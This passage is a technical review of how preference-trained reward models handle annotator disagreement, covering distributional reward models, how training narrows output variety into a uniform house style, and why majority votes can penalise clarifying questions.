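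They then checked whether a small gap could signal disagreement, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). In a divided pair, each response had an annotator who significantly preferred it. The AUROC is the chance that the model's gap is smaller on a random divided pair than on a random agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | Test data | Agreed pairs | Tied pairs | Accuracy | AUROC |
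|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 67% | 58% | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Skywork, 27B | MultiPref | 84% | 76% | 65.1% | 0.494 |
| Nemotron, 70B | MultiPref | 7.33 points | 3.48 points | 63.8% | 0.400 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% | 67.8% | 0.489 |
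| Regression, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 points | 0.86 points | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 points | 0.34 points | 67.5% | 0.481 |

On diverging pairs, the regression model trained on majority labels gave an average gap of 1.22 points, about halfway between its gaps for tied and agreed pairs. The gap widened to 1.34 on the most sharply divided pairs, where it should have been narrower. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on diverging pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs for all these models, including the ones trained on every label. That slightly overstates the similarity for the regression model, but its gaps clearly don't shrink as the vote shares would require.

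All eight AUROC figures are below 0.5, but most are indistinguishable from chance. A test set with the same make-up as the full dataset would contain only about 55 sharply divided pairs for MultiPref and 75 for HelpSteer2, which gives each figure a margin of roughly 0.08 either way. Only Nemotron's 0.400 differs from 0.5 by more than that, and it does so in the wrong direction, because its gap was usually wider on the divided pair. The two large models did no better than the small ones, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

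The accuracy figures look low partly because the researchers checked each prediction against every annotator's label. When annotators split three to one on a pair, even a perfect model can match only 75% of the labels.

### Why the vote shares don't appear in the gaps

Majority-vote labels don't record the size of a split, so models trained on them unsurprisingly fail to capture it. The failure is harder to explain in models trained on all the labels, because in theory their reward gaps should reproduce the vote shares. Zhang and colleagues show that the gaps don't do this on new pairs, but they didn't test why. Several explanations are possible, and they could all be partly right.

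The theory describes pairs whose votes are in the training data, but the test used new pairs, for which a network has to infer the split in votes from the text. Suppose some training pairs offer a long and a short reply, and annotators chose the long one unanimously in half of these pairs and split evenly in the other half. If the network can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, its best prediction for every such pair is a 75% chance that an annotator chooses the long reply. That prediction is right on average, but it gives every pair the same reward gap of 1.1, so the gap doesn't show which pairs divide annotators.

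The results fit this explanation fairly well. On MultiPref, training on all labels lowered the Bradley–Terry model's average confidence on both agreed pairs (from 79% to 67%) and tied pairs (from 66% to 58%), but didn't improve its AUROC. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also found that training on vote shares produced smaller gaps than training on majority labels.

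Lower confidence is still useful. Accuracy measures only whether a model picks the winner, so *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the observed vote share. Lower is better, and a model that answers 50% every time scores 0.25 when each pair has one recorded winner. Fang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and tested them on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The model trained on vote shares scored 0.236, while the one trained on majority labels scored 0.295, worse than answering 50% every time. On RewardBench, where the better response is usually meant to be clear, the majority-label model did slightly better, scoring 0.194 against 0.209. Training on vote shares can therefore make a model's confidence more accurate on average without teaching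 it where people disagree.

Another possible explanation is that gaps partly measure how different two responses are. Two people will rarely hold strong opposite preferences about near-identical replies. A 53-word answer and a 356-word answer give them much more to disagree about, and give a reward model more features to score differently. Sharply divided pairs would then tend to get wide gaps, which could explain an AUROC below 0.5. Treating a wide gap as the warning sign instead would give Nemotron an AUROC of 0.600. This reversal is chosen in hindsight from one small test, but it provides a baseline for models designed to detect disagreement.

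The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. A three-to-one split can count as diverging, though the correct gap between the two scores is then 1.1. Two votes for one response and two ties can count as agreement. The researchers also recorded only the size of each gap, not its direction, so any random error in the gap makes an evenly split pair, whose correct gap is zero, measure wider.

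### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional reward models predict a spread of scores so that they can distinguish strong disagreement between two groups from shared indifference. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model already implies some spread, since it can be read as assuming that the value a person places on a response is its score plus random noise, with equally variable noise for every response. A distributional model lets the amount of variation differ between responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a more general model of uncertain rewards.

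Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this as a way to detect hidden context, which can be the instructions an annotator received or a momentary lapse as well as the annotator's identity. In their mean-and-variance version, the model gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which together define a bell curve. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than one from B's:

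P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Training searches for the means and standard deviations that make the recorded choices most probable. A second version, called categorical, divides probability among a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a distribution with two peaks.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and half which was less harmful. The models didn't know which instruction lay behind each label. To measure the effect of hidden context, the researchers calculated

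r² = (variance of the mean scores across responses) / (that variance + the average variance within a response)

An r² of 1 would mean that hidden context had no effect. The mean-and-variance model gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so it detected the conflict between them. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The order is the same, but the categorical model's r² for the harmlessness data alone equals the mean-and-variance model's r² for the combined data. The measure can therefore be used to compare datasets under one method, but not to determine how much disagreement a dataset contains in absolute terms.

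### Using "slightly" and "significantly" better

The original method trains only on which response won, while Zhang and colleagues' version also uses the strength of each judgment. It takes a random draw from each response's curve and subtracts B's from A's. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs, made negative, apply to preferences for B. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted share of annotators giving each label is as close as possible to the actual share.

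Suppose both responses have the same mean. If the difference between the draws has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and that 23% will significantly prefer each response. These two pairs would look identical under a single score.

The model also accounts for people judging similar responses in similar ways. During training, it treats the two draws as more closely correlated when more annotators called a tie, which narrows the predicted spread of the difference between them.

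For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classifier that predicts what share of annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. To detect disagreement, they multiplied the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. The product is largest, at 0.25, when half the annotators give a 1 and half give a 5. It can miss milder splits, since it is zero when half give a 2 and half give a 4.

| Method | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
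|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mean-and-variance | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance with preference strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model was as accurate as the ordinary Bradley–Terry models, even though it also predicted a spread. The classifier detected disagreement best but was slightly less accurate. The original method's accuracy was barely above chance on MultiPref, but this may be because of how the researchers trained it. Fang and colleagues trained a model with the same formula on vote shares, and it did about as well as their Bradley–Terry model.

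An AUROC of 0.648 is an improvement, but the detector is still weak. If a developer flagged the 15% of pairs it rated most likely to be divided, about 27% of them would be divided, compared with 15% of pairs picked at random. The detector would miss more than 70% of the divided pairs. These estimates assume that 15% of pairs are sharply divided, as in HelpSteer2, and that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for divided pairs and for all others. On MultiPref, the 0.615 is hardly better than the 0.600 from reversing Nemotron's gaps. The new model also benefited from tuning, since the researchers used 500 development examples to set the balance between means and standard deviations.

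Detection at this level could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more annotators, which is cheaper than collecting four judgments on every pair. It is too unreliable to be the only basis for removing pairs from training or for deciding when a policy should offer more than one kind of answer.

### Different spreads can fit the same choices

A predicted spread is also hard to interpret. If a short reply has a mean of 1, a long one has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives the short reply a 76% chance of winning. Dividing all four numbers by ten doesn't change that chance, but the original numbers look like a large difference in quality with wide disagreement, and the new ones like a small difference with near-consensus. Fang and colleagues prove that choices alone can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. The zero point is also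 arbitrary, as it is for Bradley–Terry scores.

Common dataset designs make this worse because most include only two responses per prompt. Once the scale and starting point are fixed by convention, two responses leave two unknown numbers, but their vote share supplies only one equation. Three responses leave four unknowns and three equations, and the counts first match at four responses, with six of each. With only two responses, a model has to infer the missing information from other prompts by assuming that similar responses have similar curves. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary mean-and-variance model seemed to learn one quantity twice, since its means and standard deviations remained strongly correlated.

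Their solution is to add two labels, called anchors, to individual responses. One records whether the response clears a low bar for quality and the other whether it clears a high one. The shares of people who think it clears each bar are enough to calculate its mean and standard deviation. For example, with the bars at 0 and 1, shares of 95% for the low bar and 5% for the high bar give a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Shares of 60% and 40% give the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2.

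Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs also partly fix the scale of the rewards. A slight preference always corresponds to a difference of 0.5 to 1.5, so dividing every reward by ten would change the predicted labels. This works only if annotators mean the same thing by "slightly". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined whether strong judgments in HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series, predict agreement from another annotator. It notes that this kind of check can't distinguish a larger difference in value from one that is larger only relative to the noise.

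With anchors, Fang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref reached 78% to 82% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 72% to 76% for models without them. On PPE-P, however, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% of plain Bradley–Terry. The anchors also complicate the comparison because they came from the Skywork reward model or an LLM judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro or DeepSeek-V4-Flash), which gave the anchored models information about quality that the others lacked. A single judge's score can fix the scale, but it can't show how much people differ over a response. To measure that, a developer would need several people to say whether each response meets each threshold.

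Even a correctly scaled spread doesn't reveal why people chose differently. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no training method can separate firm camps, wavering and indifference when each anonymous annotator makes one forced choice. Letting annotators abstain or call a tie identifies the people with no preference. Repeating the question to the same annotators identifies lasting differences:

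(chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person disagrees with themselves) = ½ × (lasting disagreement)

Lasting disagreement here means the variance between people's average choices, with one response scored +1 and the other −1. The three populations compared earlier all choose the short necklace reply 75% of the time. Their lasting disagreement is 0.75 when everyone has a firm preference, 0.25 when half the people choose at random, and zero when everyone shares the same mild leaning.

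MultiPref's annotators could call ties, but they weren't shown the same pair twice. A model trained on their labels may learn to distinguish ties from splits, but it can't reliably tell whether a split comes from firm camps or from careless or wavering annotators. Collecting the missing labels for each pair would be expensive. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 ordinary labels per question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of labels and 64 with the option to abstain, whereas MultiPref has four labels per pair. In practice, a developer would have to pool evidence across similar pairs, which works well only if the model can recognise which pairs divide people in similar ways.

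### Two peaks, and what to do with them

If half the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, a single bell curve fitted to the ratings centres on 3, which nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this by borrowing a method from image generation. Their model starts with a random number and removes noise from it step by step until it reaches a score. Repeating this many times for one response produces a distribution of scores that can have any shape. They compared these distributions with repeated human ratings and found that the distributions had more peaks as disagreement grew.

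That is encouraging, but a model can also produce two peaks when annotators agree. For datasets that record only a winner and a loser, Wang, He and colleagues make up target scores for the two responses, a fixed distance apart. A model that can't predict whether a response would win may then produce scores near both targets, even if every annotator would make the same choice. The version they trained on ratings doesn't have this problem. Both this study and Fang and colleagues' used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' test on the strongest reward models of 2026.

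Most of these papers also penalise the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution, so that a response had to look acceptable under almost any hidden context. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The categorical model did so 32% of the time with average scores but 13% with the cautious ones, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Fang and colleagues also found that choosing responses by cautious scores gave better ones, but they judged quality with another single-score reward model, which can't show whether people with different wants were each better served.

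Cautious scoring makes sense when a divisive answer may be dangerous, but applied to style, it penalizes distinctive writing. If the cautious score is the 1st percentile of a bell curve, it lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A poem with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 would then get a cautious score of −1.33, and lose to a plainer poem with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which would get −0.20.

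## From one score to one house style

Like cautious scoring, an ordinary average score can lead training to favour plain, predictable writing if training optimises for that score strongly enough. Whether this happens in practice depends on how far training moves the policy and how uniform the policy's answers already were.

### Three kinds of sameness

A default counts as a house style only if it applies to nearly everyone and across many kinds of request that leave tone, length, format or interpretation open. For example, a model that answers every question in 50 words, whether about necklaces, hot pots, moles or quantum physics, has a house style, but one that does this only for necklaces does not.

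Researchers report three findings that can all sound like evidence of this:

- **Repetition.** One model's answers to the same prompt resemble one another.
- **Convergence.** Different models' answers to the same prompt resemble one another.
- **Rigidity.** A model keeps to its default even when a user asks for something else.

Each can occur without the others. If one model always wrote the 53-word necklace reply and another always wrote the 356-word one, both would be repetitive, but a user could get the other length by switching models. A model could also repeat itself by default but change style as soon as a user asked.

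In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said gouda all eight times, which is repetitive but unusual, since most models say cheddar. Oak made up 95% of all tree answers, which is possible only if most models repeat themselves and agree with each other. The lean towards secular and self-expression values that 21 models shared is another case of convergence.

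The best-known figures come from *Artificial Hivemind*, which turned each answer into a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. When one model answered an open-ended prompt 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The objection from Schaeffer and colleagues most weakens the lower of these between-model figures, because answers that express different ideas already score 0.70 to 0.72. The evidence that a single model repeats itself is stronger than the evidence that different models give similar answers.

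It is also unclear how much such scores reflect style. For answers to unrelated prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.111 when one model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did, so a shared style barely affected the score. But Parikh found in a pilot that a measure of this type made ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, look like the most unusual model, mainly because of the length and formatting of its answers. Its one-word answers were fairly conventional. A model can evidently have a distinctive style and ordinary ideas, and a single similarity score can't separate the two.

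### How training magnifies a small majority

A 60/40 vote for the short necklace reply gives it a lead of 0.405. If the starting model was equally likely to write either reply, the odds of a short one under the best policy are

e^(0.405·β) = (0.6 / 0.4)^β = 1.5^β

At β = 1, the policy writes the short reply 60% of the time, so its output matches the vote. With stronger optimisation, the majority's reply takes over:

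| Vote | Majority's share of outputs at β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result and report that developers typically choose settings equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. At the upper end, a 51% majority is enough to determine the policy's behaviour. Slocum and colleagues point out that this could apply even to synonyms, so the trained model may use one word almost every time if people very slightly prefer it to another.

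A lead for one answer in a pair becomes a house style because the reward model scores every prompt with the same weights. If it gives short replies a small advantage on most prompts, training shortens most answers. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar habit form when they trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset. When they asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it often named the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature produced other names, but also strings of characters that weren't words.

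The starting model can also outweigh the votes, so that a style most annotators prefer stays rare in the output. Suppose the starting model writes the short reply 1% of the time and the long one 99%. With a 60/40 vote for the short reply and β = 1, the trained policy still writes it only 1.5% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with two small models.

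Researchers blame different parts of the training objective. Slocum and colleagues blame the drift penalty, because one number controls both how closely the policy follows its starting model and how varied its answers stay. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising the average score, and describes the penalty as only opposing the collapse. The two accounts are compatible. Without a penalty, the best policy would always write the highest-scoring reply. A penalty spreads probability across more replies, but a developer who weakens it to let the model learn more also reduces variety.

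The table assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the scores match the votes. Neither assumption holds reliably. Majority-vote labels would make the gap wider than 0.405, and trained reward models' score gaps on new pairs mostly don't follow the vote shares. Training also tends to stop well short of the optimum. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and Zephyr, which had also gone through DPO at a setting equivalent to β = 10. Each version answered each of 200 questions ten times. The average number of groups of similarly worded answers per question fell from 9.28 for the base model to 8.63 after fine-tuning and 8.01 after DPO.

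That is a much smaller loss than the formula predicts at β = 10. The paper calls DPO the main cause because the share of questions with only one group of answers rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. But this is an increase from three questions to eight, and the average number of groups fell about equally in both stages. The results are stronger evidence that preference tuning causes some of the narrowing than that it causes most of it.

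Preference data could also make output more uniform even when annotators agree. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that annotators favour text that a base model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this preference adds a·log π_base to every score. Leaving aside other influences on the score, the best policy is then proportional to π_base^(1 + aβ). If the base model compares time to a river twice as often as to a thief, then with a = 0.2 and β = 10 the trained policy compares it to a river eight times as often as to a thief. Keeping every annotator's label wouldn't prevent this, because the annotators all share the preference.

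### Following variety through the training of Olmo 3

To find out which stages of training make a model repeat itself, researchers need copies from before and after each stage. The Allen Institute for AI released these copies for its Olmo 3 models, along with their training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values.

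The three lines of models start from the same base model. Think models reason before answering, while Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models went straight to reinforcement learning.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the answers varied in wording and in meaning, whether they contradicted one another, and how many effectively different answers there were. For meaning, they used the average distance between the answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks:

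| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Both lines used the same sequence of methods and had their largest drop at fine-tuning, but the drop was much larger in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples used to fine-tune Think. A model trained to imitate two related teachers will tend to answer as they do, regardless of what annotators want.

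The Instruct line also supports this explanation, though the table doesn't show how. Its fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had kept only 38% of the base model's variety, and used examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Variety then rose to 62% of the base model's level, so supervised fine-tuning can restore variety as well as remove it. But the two sets of examples also differed in content, and the Instruct set left out reasoning traces. An experiment that changed only the number of teachers would be a better test.

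Preference tuning also reduced variety. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that the Instruct model still had, or 37% of its remaining variety, which is close to the 38% gap between the fine-tuned Instruct model and the base. In the Think line, less variety remained before DPO, which removed about 11% of it.

However, these experiments can't show what averaging human disagreement does, because models supplied most of the preferences. Many of the DPO pairs came from a method called Delta Learning, which treats a stronger model's response as better than a weaker model's. GPT models judged others. The data has nothing like the four annotators who split three to one over a necklace. Zephyr has the same limitation, since its preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. To isolate the effect of disagreement, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model on the same prompts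 and candidate responses, one with all the individual human labels and the other with only one camp's labels.

RL-Zero's 93% also calls for caution, since those models stayed varied partly because training had changed them less. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, and their stories were about as good as the base model's.

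The outputs narrowed more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. None of the four measures directly tracks length, tone or layout, so the study provides strong evidence of repetition but only indirect evidence of a house style.

### Habits that precede preference training

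Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace repetition further back, to pre-training. They first tested the Olmo 3 models and Tülu 3, another open family, on 100 open-ended prompts. Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages increased the similarity only modestly. Nearly the same prompts produced the most uniform answers at each stage. Style did change late, with more formatting, such as bold text, after the final reinforcement learning stage.

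Fortier and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning creates these habits or reveals them. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors to teach it the format "[topic] is a [vehicle]". None of the metaphors was about the five test topics. After fine-tuning, the model nevertheless clearly favoured one vehicle for four of the five.

Next, they added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor was the one the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's answers. When the added metaphor compared time to a sandwich or language to a potluck, the model didn't use it, and still described time as a river in 48% of its answers on that topic. Even without fine-tuning, the base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers if the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help."

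These results are good evidence that some uniformity exists before anyone compares responses. But the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning can't introduce new habits is too strong. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in a training set of about a thousand examples were enough to teach it. The fine-tuning tests also covered only five topics and one small model.

Parikh's study of one-word answers points to the same stage. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the most common one across all 105 models was 23% in the base model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. Part of the first increase comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also examined the probabilities that base models gave to different answers. Among about six popular answers, the three base models with checkpoints from every training stage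 already ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found a similar sequence in models asked for random choices. Fine-tuning made the model settle on an answer that the base model already favoured, and preference tuning adjusted the probabilities around it.

Some habits seem to come from fine-tuning data. When Parikh asked Olmo 3.1 32B to pick any word, the base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, and DPO and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write 20,000 stories, and half of them contained a lighthouse. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring pairing of a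 character called Elias with a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. If developers train on text from the same few models, such habits could spread between companies without annotators playing any part.

Fine-tuning on many people's answers can instead bring a model's variety closer to the human level. Skobelev and colleagues measured the chance that two answers to the same question match, then divided the model's chance by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices. Three of the four models tested on opinion surveys began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth began near 1. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, typical ratios for all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers sometimes moved models further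 from the human level, raising the fourth model's ratio to 2.22 on one survey. On programming problems, two models began more varied than people and two less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contains hundreds of people's answers to one question. It is more likely to contain one polished answer, so a model can imitate it perfectly and still lose most of the variety in how people would have replied. The Think models show what can happen when the examples come from very few sources. Skobelev and colleagues' results show that a developer could preserve more variety, but their tests covered multiple-choice opinions and code, so it is uncertain whether their approach would work for length and tone.

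Finished models also differ a good deal in how uniform their answers are. DeepSeek released two versions of one model, V3-0324 and V3.2, with no new pre-training run between them. The older version gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while the newer one did so in only 7. Later training decisions can evidently make a model more or less repetitive, whatever the base model favours.

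### Models compared with people

Researchers need to know how varied human answers are before they can say that models are too uniform. "Time is a river" is an old human metaphor, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that a model that uses it often may be reproducing human habits. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

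Parikh avoided this problem by using word lists that American students had produced around 2004. Across 20 categories, such as trees, the most popular answer made up 36% of the students' first responses and 69% of the models' answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. To separate agreement between models from individual models repeating themselves, Parikh also gave each model one vote per category, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer then received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the students'.

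This is the clearest evidence that models' answers match one another more than people's do, because it involves no similarity scores or LLM judges. But it applies to the choice of an example, and Parikh says the test doesn't cover tone or style. The comparison is also uneven, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave only one. Some of the human variety also comes from context that models lack. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models' answers included Japan, France and others.

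### When less variety is better

Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. On the HumanEval programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost variety had come from wrong answers. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on prompts with checkable instructions, such as a required format, 83% did. Tuning therefore narrows the range of correct answers, but on some tasks by much less than the total loss suggests.

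Quality can improve even on tasks with no single correct answer. An LLM judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the tuned stories were much more alike. A reader who wants one good story is better off with the tuned model. But base models are easy to beat because they follow requests poorly, and the result doesn't show that stories have to be similar to be good. The judge also compared stories one pair at a time, so repetition across many stories didn't count against the tuned models.

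When a model gives a single answer and can't tell which reply the user wants, always writing the majority's choice satisfies more users than varying the reply at random. Suppose 60% of users want the short necklace reply and 40% want the long one. Always writing the short reply satisfies 60% of them. Writing it at random 60% of the time, to match the split, satisfies only 52% on average, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

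That defence is much weaker when people compare or combine answers. Someone who asks for four ideas, or a class of students who all ask for an essay topic, would benefit from a policy that varies its answers. The defence also assumes that the vote measured what users want, and that the larger camp stays the same across kinds of request. Even then, 40% of users would still get the wrong length every time unless they could change it.

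### Asking for another style

Users can often get a different style by asking for it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested this for the em dash, which many readers associate with chatbots. When explicitly told to avoid it, GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 5.41. The newer GPT-5.4 used 0.29, Claude Opus 4.6 used 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used none. OpenAI seems to have largely trained this rigidity out of its newer model.

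A model's whole character is harder to change than its punctuation. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), which proposes a way to strengthen a developer's instructions, argues that models tend to fall back on a generic, educated and accommodating assistant, and that this default often overrides a requested persona that conflicts with it. For example, a user who asks for a blunt, impatient editor may get one that calls itself blunt but stays courteous.

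Asking a model for something different works less well than asking for something specific. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but the models had mostly switched to new defaults, with durian and rambutan making up 78% of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar result when they asked for metaphors from a poet known for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the effective number of ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

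*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that a model may be able to describe the range of possible answers but not choose among them at random. For example, it could correctly report that people are divided over long and short answers, then write the same length every time. A model's ability to describe different tastes is therefore weak evidence that its own answers will reflect them.

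Chat products also let users save standing instructions, and some offer preset personalities. People who know what they want and take the trouble to use these options are less bound by the default, but everyone else still gets the style that training made most likely. Style settings also can't correct a misunderstanding about the task. For example, someone who has asked for brief, plain answers and wants to get rid of a mole on their skin may still get an answer about the animal.

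## Why clarifying questions lose, and when they should win

Asking "Garden moles or moles on your skin?" would take one line and prevent that mistake. Preference training could discourage such questions in two ways. Annotators usually judge only the next reply, so they don't credit a question for the better answer it leads to. Even annotators who see the full benefit of a question can vote it down, because most of them may be better off with an immediate answer.

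### Judging a question before its answer

In ordinary preference data, the conversation stops at the candidate responses. Suppose one response is a 120-word guide to garden moles and the other asks which kind of mole the user means. An annotator can judge the guide by reading it, but to choose the question, they have to imagine the user's reply and the answer that would follow, then decide whether that answer would be worth the wait. An annotator who hasn't noticed that "mole" has a second meaning has even less reason to pick the question, because it will seem to ask something obvious.

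Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. If they are right, showing annotators the rest of the conversation should help, but it wouldn't stop a majority from voting against a useful question.

### How a majority can defeat a useful question

As an illustration, suppose 60% of users mean a request in sense X and 40% mean it in sense Y. A right answer is worth 1 to a user and a wrong one 0. Asking first always leads to the right answer but takes the user a little time and effort, so it is worth 0.9.

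The 60% who mean X get 1 from a direct answer to X and 0.9 from a clarifying question, so they vote for the answer. The 40% who mean Y get 0 from that answer and 0.9 from the question, so they vote for the question. The direct answer wins, although it is worth only 0.6 on average and asking is worth 0.9. The votes don't record that the majority gains 0.1 from the direct answer while the minority loses 0.9. If the starting model was equally likely to ask or to answer, a policy trained with a weak drift penalty (a multiplier of 1/5, or β = 5) would answer directly 88% of the time.

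If asking a clarifying question lowers the value of the reply by c, asking is worth 1 − c to everyone. Asking therefore has the higher average value when c is below 0.4, but a majority vote favours the direct answer whenever c is above zero. This means the majority picks the worse reply when c is between 0 and 0.4. Above 0.4, the direct answer wins both the vote and the average.

More generally, if a share p of users mean the most common reading, asking has the higher average value when

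c < 1 − p

If 95% of people who ask about moles mean the garden kind, a clarifying question is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.05, where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, the model should answer about garden moles, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

The voting problem arises only under two conditions. First, a majority of users must share one reading. If users split 45%, 35% and 20% between three readings, a direct answer to the most common one satisfies only 45%, and the other 55% vote for the question. Second, the majority must prefer the direct answer fairly consistently. In the 60/40 case, if everyone else votes for the question, the direct answer wins only if more than 83% of the people who mean X choose it. Many of them might not, since they value it only 0.1 more than the question. But an annotator who can't see the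 later answer may value the question at much less than 0.9, so judging a single turn makes the voting problem more likely.

### Questions in preference data

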